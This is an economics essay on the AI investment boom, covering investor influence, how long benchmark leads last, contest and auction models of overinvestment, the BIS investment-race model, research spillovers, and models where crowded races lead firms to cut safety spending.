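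If investors thought this spending was buying a valuable chance of dominance, the shares should have risen. One-day movements are weak evidence, though, particularly for Meta. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's shares first rose 5% that evening, and that a judge had ordered the company to pay $25 billion in penalties hours before the results. Still, it looks doubtful that investors in the hyperscalers are paying for a chance of dominance. Executives seem to be driving the spending, and they can pay for most of it with profits from other businesses.

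AI developers have come to depend more on investors, but that doesn't give investors control. According to its prospectus, Anthropic gives its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and lets a trust with no financial stake choose most of the board. Anthropic's shareholders can't order it to speed up, so they affect its pace mainly through how much money they provide and at what price.

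### Would a lead last?

Dominance is worth trillions only if competitors can't quickly catch up, but they can on ordinary benchmarks. Rolfes estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months.

The usual reason to expect a more lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" in its prospectus, treats it as the core of its business plan, and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic added in its amended prospectus of 2 November that its next models may soon reach the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, although no existing model has. Anthropic also admitted there that its research had once sped up substantially without the company noticing in time.

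A prospectus is meant to attract buyers as well as warn them, so these passages need some discounting. There is other evidence that AI already does much of the work. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged by June, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. (Eight times as much code does not mean research is eight times faster.)

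Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and AI makes research three times faster once a company reaches a certain level. The leader does 18 months' worth of work in the six months before its competitor reaches that level, so the gap between their models triples. But the competitor's research then speeds up by the same amount, so it is still only six months behind. To dominate for good, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to stop the competitor from following, perhaps by taking so many of its customers that it could no longer raise money.

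Amodei doubts that AI will become a monopoly. Monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Amodei thinks AI will be more like cloud computing, with three or four companies protected by the enormous cost of entry. Amodei adds that if AI can build AI, that ability might spread through the economy and leave nobody with a lasting advantage. Amodei has a motive to say this, and jokes about lawyers who dislike the word "monopoly".

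On that view, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing price may make sense even if the company has no chance of dominance. Amodei finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030. If it reaches $2 trillion and three or four companies share it equally, each gets about $500–670 billion, close to the $535–700 billion needed to justify the listing price. But this argument depends on a very optimistic forecast from Amodei, whose company is selling the shares.

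### Does easy money bring in more developers?

The best evidence that money changes which technologies people pursue comes from venture capital. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them through 2010. Start-ups that were first funded in hot markets, when many others were also getting money, were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more when they did. Hot-market start-ups also filed more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

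Investors in hot markets seem to have backed riskier and more original ideas. Carelessness alone would have led to more failures, but not to the larger successes. The most experienced investors also made this shift, so an influx of novices can't fully explain it.

Hot markets might also happen because there are more exciting ideas to fund. To separate the effect of money from the effect of better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies with steady profits. Pension funds and other large investors often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds tend to raise more too, even if there are no new inventions to back. The extra venture funding that followed large buyout fundraising, five to eight quarters later, produced the same pattern of more failures and bigger successes.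 This suggests that money itself changes what investors back, but something else, such as general optimism, could have encouraged both buyouts and risky start-ups.

An earlier paper, *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011), offers an explanation. A radical start-up needs several rounds of funding before it earns much, and each investor worries that nobody will pay for the next round. When money is plentiful, that worry fades and more radical projects get started. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that the usual projects still get funded.

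Investors also have a reason to back several competing companies. In Dicks and Fulghieri's model (*Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation*, 2021), investors who dislike unknown odds become more optimistic about each uncertain project when they can invest in several at once. Funding several AI developers may therefore feel safer than funding one, although it also pays for more competitors.

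These findings make it plausible that the AI boom has brought in developers who would otherwise not have started. They are weaker evidence of how fast the leaders move. Half the companies in the 2013 study that went public were worth less than $151 million just before they did, far less than a modern AI developer is worth.

### What developers do with the money

Investors' money affects the leaders most directly by paying for larger training runs. Amodei gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the model's successor, which leaves it $8 billion short over the two years, and it has to raise that money from outside.

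Without that money, the company could spend only its $2 billion of profit on the successor, a fifth as much. It would probably still build the larger model eventually, as revenue from customers grew, so in this example investors get the model built sooner.

The effect on progress is smaller than the effect on spending. Amodei says returns to research spending are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement. By that rule, going from $2 billion to $10 billion yields about 70% of the improvement from a tenfold increase. By contrast, Pejic claims that model quality often rises in direct proportion to spending. If that were true, the richest company would quickly pull away, and benchmark leads would last longer than they do.

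Money also comes with bills. Developers have to order computing power a year or two before they use it, and often owe a minimum payment even if they have too few customers. Amodei described a company that pays $100 billion a year for computing and expects to use half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The middle row of this table is Amodei's example, and the other rows apply the same ratio of revenue to computing:

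| Customer demand | Revenue | Computing for customers | Computing left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion loss |
| As expected | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion profit |
| Strong | $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion profit |

When demand is weak, an AI company has more computing power left for research, as long as investors cover the loss. Once they stop, the company needs revenue quickly, and releasing a better model is one of the few ways to get it. So the pressure to release early should be strongest when a company has made large spending commitments and then struggles to raise more money.

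Anthropic has little of that problem for now, because its listing left it with enough cash for years. OpenAI may have a bigger problem. By Pejic's figures, OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $14 billion, 24 times Anthropic's. But companies can face commercial pressure even when they have plenty of cash. According to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei conceded in the February interview that Anthropic struggles to balance its mission with making money.

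### Are companies responding to each other?

If rivalry drives spending, a company should raise its budget when a competitor does, even if demand from its own customers hasn't grown. All four hyperscalers raised their spending forecasts for 2026 between January and October. Rivalry could explain this, but so could growing demand for AI, which would have led them all to spend more at the same time.

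Meta is the most useful case because it has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 80% more than a year earlier, and released its first frontier model a week before reporting those results. Demand for that model can't explain data centres that Meta planned years before. But Meta also uses AI in its advertising business, where revenue is growing quickly, so some of the spending would make sense without a race.

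Release dates are harder to interpret. Anthropic's best coding model in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 was out by late October. That is a short interval, but version numbers don't measure progress. AI that writes most of a company's code could also shorten the gap between releases, even if funding stayed the same. To find the effect of funding, we would need to compare developers whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to their technology, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did for start-ups. That will be difficult because there are so few leading developers.

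### Other reasons to race

Some executives would race even if no investor cared about dominance. Zuckerberg's argument depends mostly on the belief that superintelligence might come soon. Someone who believes this wants to build quickly with whatever money is available, and cheap capital only makes that easier.

Rivalry between countries gives companies a second motive to race. In December 2025 Amodei said that competition between companies and with authoritarian countries created "a lot of pressure to push things". In August 2026 Zuckerberg argued that delaying American models by even a month could put the country's lead in AI at significant risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The argument suits companies that want to avoid regulation, but many people in government agree with it. A commentary from ORF Middle East even recommends that the United States keep an AI bubble going,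 because a collapse would let China overtake it. If politicians agree, rivalry between countries could sustain the investment, instead of the investment sustaining the rivalry.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American leaders with far less money, which also counts against the idea that capital sets the pace. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the boom will most likely end in "massive capital destruction" in the United States as cheaper Chinese models take customers. In *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026), Porat rejected this warning, calling it illogical to think that a company with more demand than it can serve couldn't earn a return. But demand depends on price. American telecom carriers also had fast-growing traffic, and they still lost money when prices fell faster than traffic grew.

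Cheap competitors would make dominance less valuable, which lowers *D* and should weaken the bet. But American spending could still be setting the pace at the frontier while Chinese developers follow at a much lower cost. Following usually costs less than leading, because the leader pays to find out which methods work.

### Does costly entry leave fewer racers?

Abundant investment brings in new developers when a technology is cheap to try, but it can keep them out later, because newcomers need more money to compete as the leaders spend more on each model. Amodei puts the cost of entry at something like $100 billion, and points out that a new competitor would also reduce the profits that attracted it.

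Pejic argues that this has already turned AI into a race between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, and Google has profits from its other businesses. OpenAI has neither, and investors who can compare its accounts with Anthropic's might value it well below its $1.25 trillion target. At a low valuation, OpenAI would raise less cash and find it harder to keep up.

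It is too early to rule out OpenAI. Its revenue was growing by roughly 50% a quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's, and ChatGPT is still the most popular AI product among consumers. Even with fewer companies, the race might not slow down, since two well-funded companies close together may have more reason to hurry than five that are far apart.

Meta's arrival also suggests that the cost of entry mainly keeps out companies that must raise the money from investors. Meta could spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter from its profits before it had a frontier model to sell.

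## Why do rivals together invest more than is efficient?

A company that spends more to beat its competitors gains the customers it takes from them, but society gains little when a customer only switches supplier. Companies in a race therefore tend to spend too much in total. *The AI investment race*, the BIS working paper, estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times on less favourable assumptions. But companies usually do too little research, because most of the benefit goes to others, and it is unclear which effect is larger for AI.

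### The basic contest

In the earlier two-firm example, each firm could spend only 10 or 30. Economists usually let any number of firms spend any amount, and call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a prize *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

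*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

Each extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by a little less than the dollar before it. The firm should stop when one more dollar adds exactly one dollar of expected prize, which happens when *V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Equal firms all spend the same, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Putting this into the equation gives:

- spending by each firm: *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²
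- spending by all firms together: *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*
- expected profit of each firm: *V*/*n*²

With five firms and a $1 trillion prize, each firm spends $160 billion and together they spend $800 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion on average, so it expects a profit of $40 billion. The winner makes $840 billion and the other four lose $160 billion each.

| Number of firms | Spending by each | Spending by all | Expected profit of each |
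|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

As more firms join, each one spends less, but together they use up more of the prize.

The five firms would do much better if they agreed to spend $16 billion each. Each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and would expect a profit of $184 billion. But a firm that broke the agreement and spent $189 billion would win about 75% of the time and expect a profit of $558 billion, so the firms would need a way to enforce the agreement.

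Naudé, Gries and Dimitri use an innovation contest to model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They see the winner-takes-all prize as a strong motive for large firms to invest, and show how a government could steer the contest towards a better result.

A single winner is an extreme assumption. Amodei, for instance, expects three or four companies to share the AI market. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 paper by Clark and Riis that shows how to model several winners. If the $1 trillion is split into three equal prizes, and no firm can win more than one, the five firms spend about $522 billion in total. With four equal prizes, they spend about $321 billion. Firms spend less when there are more prizes because most of them will win one anyway.

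### When everyone overestimates the prize

If all five firms believe the prize is $2 trillion when it is really $1 trillion, each spends $320 billion and expects a profit of $80 billion. Together they spend $1.6 trillion, which is $600 billion more than the prize is worth, so each loses $120 billion on average.

Firms can lose money overall with smaller errors than this. Their total spending exceeds the prize's true value once they overestimate it by a factor of more than *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of firms. Two firms would have to believe the prize is worth more than twice its true value. With five firms, an overestimate of more than 25% is enough, and with ten, about 11%. The threshold is lower with more firms because their combined spending would be close to the prize's value even if they estimated it correctly.

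One optimist does much less damage than five. If only one of the five firms believes in the $2 trillion prize, and the others know this, that firm spends $494 billion and the others cut back to about $99 billion each. The total is $889 billion, still below the true prize. The optimist's real expected profit is $62 billion, compared with $40 billion if it had correct beliefs, because its competitors respond to its optimism by spending less.

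A company could therefore gain from convincing rivals that it will spend whatever it takes. Zuckerberg's remark about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars might help convince them, whether or not he intended it to. There is little sign that it deterred them, since the other hyperscalers raised their spending forecasts in 2026.

### If the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the firm that spends the most is certain to win and the losers still pay, whereas in the basic contest a firm that spends less can win by luck.

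Because the higher spender is certain to win, spending is unpredictable. Suppose two firms want the $1 trillion prize and both plan to spend $300 billion. Either could win outright by spending one dollar more, so neither plan is stable. If the bidding approaches $1 trillion, a firm does better to drop out. The only stable outcome is for each firm to choose at random, with every amount from zero to $1 trillion equally likely. Against a rival that does this, a firm that spends $300 billion wins 30% of the time, so it gets back $300 billion on average. Any other amount in that range also breaks even on average, so the expected profit is always zero.

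On average the two firms spend exactly $1 trillion between them, twice as much as in the basic contest. Half the time they spend more than that, so together they can spend more than the prize is worth without either making a mistake.

AI probably falls between a contest and an auction. Suppose that spending twice as much as a rival makes a firm 2^*r* times as likely to win as that rival. The basic contest has *r* = 1, and a higher *r* makes it more like an auction. For moderate values of *r*, total spending is *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With five firms, that is $400 billion if *r* is 0.5 and the full $1 trillion if *r* is 1.25. Nobody has a good estimate of *r* for AI, but it is high if customers flock to a slightly better chatbot and lower if, as Amodei says, a tenfold increase in spending buys only a modest improvement.

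In either version, firms with correct beliefs shouldn't together spend more than the prize on average. Each firm could stay out and lose nothing, so none would enter if it expected a loss. Their combined expected profit is the prize minus their total expected spending, and it can't be negative if no firm expects a loss.

That argument fails when staying out is costly. Goswami describes large technology firms in this position, since one that falls behind in AI could lose its existing business. Suppose each of the five firms has a business that will lose $500 billion of its value unless the firm wins. The difference between winning and losing is $1.5 trillion. Each firm spends $240 billion, and the total of $1.2 trillion exceeds the $1 trillion prize even though everyone's beliefs are correct. Each firm expects to end up $440 billion worse off, which is less than the $500 billion it would lose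 by staying out.

This is probably a better description of Alphabet or Microsoft than of a start-up, which has no older business to protect. (Staying out is also no protection against a disaster that somebody else's AI causes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms in a sufficiently crowded market race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.)

### Why it helps to move first

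So far we have assumed that all the firms choose at the same time. If one firm can commit its money first, visibly and irreversibly, it may discourage the others.

With five firms and the $1 trillion prize, a firm that moves first does best by committing $437.5 billion. The other four respond by spending about $109 billion each instead of $160 billion. The leader then has a 50% chance of winning, and its expected profit rises from $40 billion to $62.5 billion, while each of the others expects a profit of about $16 billion. Total spending rises from $800 billion to $875 billion because the leader adds more than the followers cut. With only two equal firms, moving first makes no difference in this contest, because the leader's best choice is still to spend $250 billion.

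An established firm has a further reason to move early. Suppose it earns $100 billion a year alone, but if a competitor enters, the two will cut prices and earn $35 billion each. The established firm would pay up to $65 billion a year to keep the competitor out, while the competitor would pay at most $35 billion a year to enter. Gilbert and Newbery, whom *The AI investment race* cites, made this argument about patents in 1982. It could explain heavy spending by Google, whose search business has a lot to lose from chatbots.

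Not every firm can be first, so if all five rush to commit, they cancel out each other's advantage but still give up the chance to learn more before spending.

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be $2 trillion or nothing, and firms will find out which in a year. If they commit now, each spends $160 billion, as before, because the prize is worth $1 trillion on average. If the prize turns out to be nothing, together they have wasted $800 billion. If they all wait, each spends $320 billion when the prize is real and nothing when it isn't. Their average spending and profit are the same either way, but if they wait, they never build for a market that doesn't exist. A firm can't safely wait on its own, though, because the others may have taken the market by the time it finds out whether the prize is real.

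### The BIS model

BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul combined these ideas with debt and circular financing in *The AI investment race*, which the BIS published in July 2026. In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. They rush to invest before they know how productive AI will be, because investing early gives them a head start, and they fund some of this investment with debt and circular financing. The boom continues if AI proves productive enough for revenue to support the investment, but turns into a bust if revenue disappoints.

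Debt makes the bust worse because AI hardware is specialised. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips, $80 billion of it with borrowed money. Revenue is lower than expected, and the chips will earn only $70 billion for whoever keeps running them. A company without debt would run them and lose $30 billion. But if this company's loans fall due and it can't borrow again, it has to sell the chips. Few buyers outside the industry can use them, and other AI companies' revenue has fallen short too. If the best offer is $40 billion, the lenders lose half their money and the shareholders lose everything.

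Economists call this a fire sale. Part of the loss is a transfer, since whoever buys the chips for $40 billion gets a bargain. The rest of society loses if the chips go to someone who makes worse use of them, or if losses force lenders to cut off credit to healthy companies. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, fire-sale losses grow with debt.

Debt can also encourage companies to take more risk. If a bet pays off, the shareholders keep what is left after they repay a fixed amount. If it fails badly, the lenders bear part of the loss. Brander and Lewis showed in 1986 that this can make indebted firms compete more aggressively.

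Circular stakes spread the damage when an AI developer fails, because a cloud company that owns part of it may then struggle to pay its own suppliers. Rungcharoenkitkul traced these links and found that one firm's failure could spread to others, especially in more concentrated networks.

Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to match company accounts and the terms of disclosed deals. In what he calls a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. When demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls, they invest about three times the efficient amount. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely.

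If these ratios applied directly to the roughly $730 billion that the four hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion in the first case and $240 billion in the second.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) used the same model to estimate what the industry would have left after paying for its investment and its debts. It considered total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, a range that includes a projection of $3–4 trillion by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It compared a scenario in which AI earns all the revenue that companies hope for with one in which its productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing collapses. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes investment up, and in bad scenarios it could become negative. The 50% drop is an assumption, so the results show how exposed the industry would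 be to a disappointment but not how likely one is.

### Which assumptions drive these numbers?

Company accounts and deal terms show how much AI firms have spent and borrowed, but estimating how much it would have been best to spend requires assumptions about the market.

The elasticity of demand is the most important factor, judging by how much the result changes with it. If the industry adds 10% more computing power and demand has an elasticity of 2, the price only has to fall by about 5% for customers to use it all, and revenue rises by about 5%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by about 17%, and revenue drops by 9%. When demand is this inelastic, society has little use for the extra capacity, but each firm may still want to build it to take customers from the others.

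AI demand looks elastic at the moment, since companies can sell all the computing power they have, and this favours the lower figure of 1.5. But the shortage is evidence about demand for today's capacity at today's prices, while the model concerns capacity that firms are committing to years ahead.

The model also assumes that a few firms will take most of the market, which gives rivals a reason to overspend. But companies have so far held leads in AI only briefly, and there is only weak evidence that investors expect one company to dominate.

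The size of the prize may depend on how far automation goes. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) argues that AI could shift so much income from workers into further investment that the consumer market shrinks, reducing the reward for new AI. The BIS report describes a scenario based on this work in which growth first rises and then falls below its historical rate of 2% a year. Firms that foresee this would stop investing in further automation, but others would overestimate the prize.

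### How much of the benefit goes to others?

Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) attributes overinvestment to creative destruction, in which each new product replaces an older one. Innovating firms invest too much because they ignore the competitors' profits that they destroy. The article adds that the gap between what firms gain and what society gains widens when a handful of firms control most of the computing power.

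The theory of creative destruction doesn't always imply overinvestment. In the best-known version, which Aghion and Howitt published in 1992, firms can do too much research or too little, because they ignore both the harm to competitors and the benefit to customers and to later inventors who build on their work.

Extending the basic contest shows how much depends on the second effect. Suppose the industry's revenue rises with the square root of its total spending, so doubling revenue takes four times the spending. Five firms share the revenue in proportion to their spending, and each dollar of revenue brings society *s* dollars of benefit.

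Say the industry has spent $100 billion and earns $100 billion. One more dollar of spending brings the firm that spends it about 90 cents of revenue, but raises the whole industry's revenue by only 50 cents. The other 40 cents comes from competitors. Society's gain is 50 cents times *s*. If *s* is less than 1.8, the firm gains more than society does and the industry overinvests. If *s* is more than 1.8, it underinvests. The full solution is that firms spend (1.8/*s*)² times the efficient amount:

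| Benefit to society per dollar of revenue | Spending relative to the efficient level |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 3.2 times |
| $1.50 | 1.4 times |
| $1.80 | The efficient level |
| $3.00 | 0.4 times |
| $5.00 | 0.1 times |

These numbers are only an illustration, and the BIS model is far more detailed. But they show that under the same rivalry, investment can be far too high or far too low, depending on a number nobody has measured for AI.

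### Why research usually gets too little money

Research in general seems to benefit others greatly. Nordhaus's finding that American producers kept only a small fraction of the value of their innovations suggests this, and other economists have estimated the returns more directly.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen tried to separate how a firm's research helps other firms from how it hurts competitors. They measured how similar American firms' technologies were and, separately, how much the firms competed for the same customers. A company tended to benefit when firms with similar technology did more research, but its market value tended to fall when its direct competitors did. The benefits were larger overall. They estimated that research returned about 55% a year to society and about 21% to the firm that paid for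 it, so firms did much less research than would have been best.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, looked at the whole economy instead, which avoids counting one firm's gain without its competitor's loss. They compared what a country spends on innovation with the growth it gets. For example, if a country spends 3% of one year's GDP on research and this permanently raises its output by 1.5%, the gain at an interest rate of 5% is worth 30% of GDP, or ten times the cost. They found it hard to get the average return below $4 for every $1 spent, even on conservative assumptions. The calculation depends on how much of a country's growth comes from deliberate research.

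If AI research were typical, society would want more of it. AI developers catch up with each other quickly, which suggests that the benefits of their research spread.

AI could also be worthwhile for society even if its investors lose money. According to the BIS report, estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth tend to be below 1% over the long run. If AI added half a percentage point a year for ten years, American output would be about 5% higher, or roughly $1.6 trillion a year at today's GDP. If AI companies kept a tenth of that, they would get $160 billion a year, much less than the hyperscalers are spending, and everyone else would get $1.4 trillion.

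But these estimates don't justify the current level of spending, because they are averages, and overinvestment depends on the value of the last few hundred billion dollars. A race can lead several companies to pay for the same discovery at about the same time, which makes the last dollar less valuable than the average one.

Most AI capital expenditure goes on data centres and chips, and only part of that supports research. Other companies can learn from a new training method, but they can't use a chip that is already busy. The case that research gets too little money is therefore strongest for ideas that others can copy, and much weaker for data centres that a company builds mainly to serve customers before its rivals do. AI companies could be spending too little on those ideas and too much on those data centres.

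### What if AI becomes a commodity?

AI would be a commodity if many companies sold models that customers could easily swap for one another. No company could then charge much more than the cost of running its models, so being ahead would bring little reward.

According to *Stanford Economic Review*, cheap competitors such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek make innovation less rewarding by shortening the time that a leader can earn high profits, but they could also push companies to race harder to stay at the frontier.

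In the basic contest, the size of the prize usually affects total spending more than the number of competitors does. Going from five firms to ten raises total spending from 80% of the prize to 90%, but total spending still falls if the prize also shrinks by more than about 11%. For example, five firms competing for $1 trillion would spend $800 billion in total, while ten firms competing for $200 billion would spend $180 billion.

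Shorter leads alone might not slow the race, though. Suppose the leader earns $300 billion a year. If each lead lasts three years, the prize is $900 billion, and five firms together spend $720 billion on each round, or $240 billion a year. If each lead lasts one year, the prize is $300 billion, and they still spend $240 billion a year. (This ignores interest.) Annual spending falls only if cheap competitors also reduce what the leader earns while it is ahead.

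A commodity market would also make overinvestment in computing power less likely. In the square-root example with many small sellers, investing an extra dollar brings a firm nearly a dollar of revenue but raises the industry's revenue by only 50 cents. With this demand, customers as a group get $2 of benefit for every dollar they pay, so the extra investment also brings society a full dollar of benefit. Customers gain what competitors lose from lower prices, and companies build about the right amount if they forecast demand correctly.

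Every AI developer has to pay to train its own model before it can sell anything. If ten companies each spend $10 billion to train nearly identical models, $90 billion of the $100 billion total duplicates work one company could have done. Mankiw and Whinston showed in 1986 that when products are the same and entry is expensive, too many firms tend to enter, because each newcomer takes some of its sales from existing firms. Keeping newcomers out also has a drawback, since a single developer with no competition could charge far more.

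The timing would also matter, because companies could plan for a smaller prize if they learned today that AI was going to be a commodity. If they find out only after building for dominance, they will already have spent the money, as the telecom carriers had when the price of a long-distance circuit collapsed.

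## When does a richer or more crowded race become less safe?

Extra money usually brings a dangerous technology sooner. Whether it also makes a disaster more likely depends on how many developers share the money, how much they owe, and how much a small lead is worth. Economists who have modelled this disagree even about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

### Cutting safety to win

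In the basic contest, a firm that spends more puts only its own money at risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that adds the risk of disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance that it causes a disaster. The losers' safety makes no difference, because nobody uses their AI.

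More teams usually make this race more dangerous. Suppose no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. So each team has less to lose by cutting safety as more teams join.

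Knowing more also makes the race more dangerous. Suppose skill varies by up to 2 points, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams take fewer risks if losing matters less to them. If they value a rival's success halfway between their own success and a disaster, the 60% in the table falls to 20%.

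Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If teams know only their own skill, and skill varies by up to 10 points, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

The teams in that model have no budgets, so it can't show what an investment boom would do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to cause a disaster.

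Giving every firm more money also makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. Below that level, firms gain from AGI on average. Above it, they expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, because staying out would not protect them from a disaster.

A simplified example, which is not the paper's own, shows why the sign changes. Suppose the chance of disaster equals the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 100. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. If it spent everything on speed, a poor firm would take ten years on average to reach AGI alone, and a rich firm would take one year. When each firm makes its best choice given what the others do, the results are:

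| Number of firms | Poor firms: chance of disaster | Poor firms: average wait | Rich firms: chance of disaster | Rich firms: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21 years | 21% | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25% | 13 years | 25% | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 27% | 7.5 years | 28% | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | 31% | 0.3 years |

When there are two rich firms, each expects AGI to be worth 18 on average, even after allowing for disaster. Each therefore loses by waiting, and impatience is one reason to favour speed. Extra money shortens the wait whatever a firm does, so impatience matters less and firms can put a larger share into safety.

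With five rich firms, each expects to lose 14, because it will probably not win but would suffer from anyone's disaster. This makes delay valuable, which holds firms back. But when every firm has more money, AGI will come soon anyway, so one firm can delay it very little by holding back, and it shifts money towards speed instead. Dropping out would roughly double a firm's expected loss.

In this example, the number of firms matters more than their wealth. If investors split the money of two rich firms among five firms, the chance of disaster would rise from 21% to 28%, and the average wait would fall from 2.3 years to 1.8. This suggests that extra capital is most dangerous when it funds new developers. Funding existing developers could even help if there are few enough of them.

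The critical number of firms is three only because of the values chosen for this example, and nobody knows what it is for AI. Even if Pejic is right that the race has narrowed to Anthropic and Google, we can't be sure that two firms is below the critical number. The example also assumes that safety depends on what share of its money a firm spends on safety. If safety research needs years as well as money, as in Gan's scenario, the shorter wait is itself a danger. But if safety depends on the amount spent rather than the share, extra funding would help more often.

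The result complicates the case for limiting developers' access to computing power. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that it may be better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The economists also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go more slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. In the basic contest, by contrast, a firm gains by convincing others that it will spend heavily.

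### Could two competitors be worse than ten?

One of the same economists had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and help its owner compete, but past some unknown point they cause a disaster that kills everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player who is stricter than its rivals therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, so all the players end up with equally loose restrictions.

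In Polborn's numerical example, players would accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for a 10% chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If small differences in strength have ten times as much effect on who wins, the chances rise to 42%, 32% and 21%.

Adding players makes the race safer because a player that slightly loosens its safety precautions is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. The danger to that player doesn't shrink in the same way, since a disaster would kill it however many others died. This result holds only if players fear disaster at least as much as they want to win. A larger prize makes them less careful. If two players value winning twice as much, the chance of disaster in the example rises from 6.7% to 12%.

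### When would a firm choose to stop?

In the models discussed so far, firms choose a level of risk once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. While the leader is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

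A firm stops when the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress falls to the disaster rate. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year, and another year of progress would permanently raise that by 10%, or $1 billion. If that year carries an 8% risk of a disaster that wipes out the firm's profit, the expected loss of existing profit is $0.8 billion a year. This is less than the gain, so the firm continues. If the risk is 12%, the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, so the firm stops.

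If AI were ten times as profitable, the gain would be $10 billion and the expected loss would be $8 billion in one case and $12 billion in the other, so the firm would make the same decisions. The condition depends on the slope of log π, where π is profit. Since log(*k*π) = log *k* + log π, multiplying profit by any constant *k* leaves the slope unchanged.

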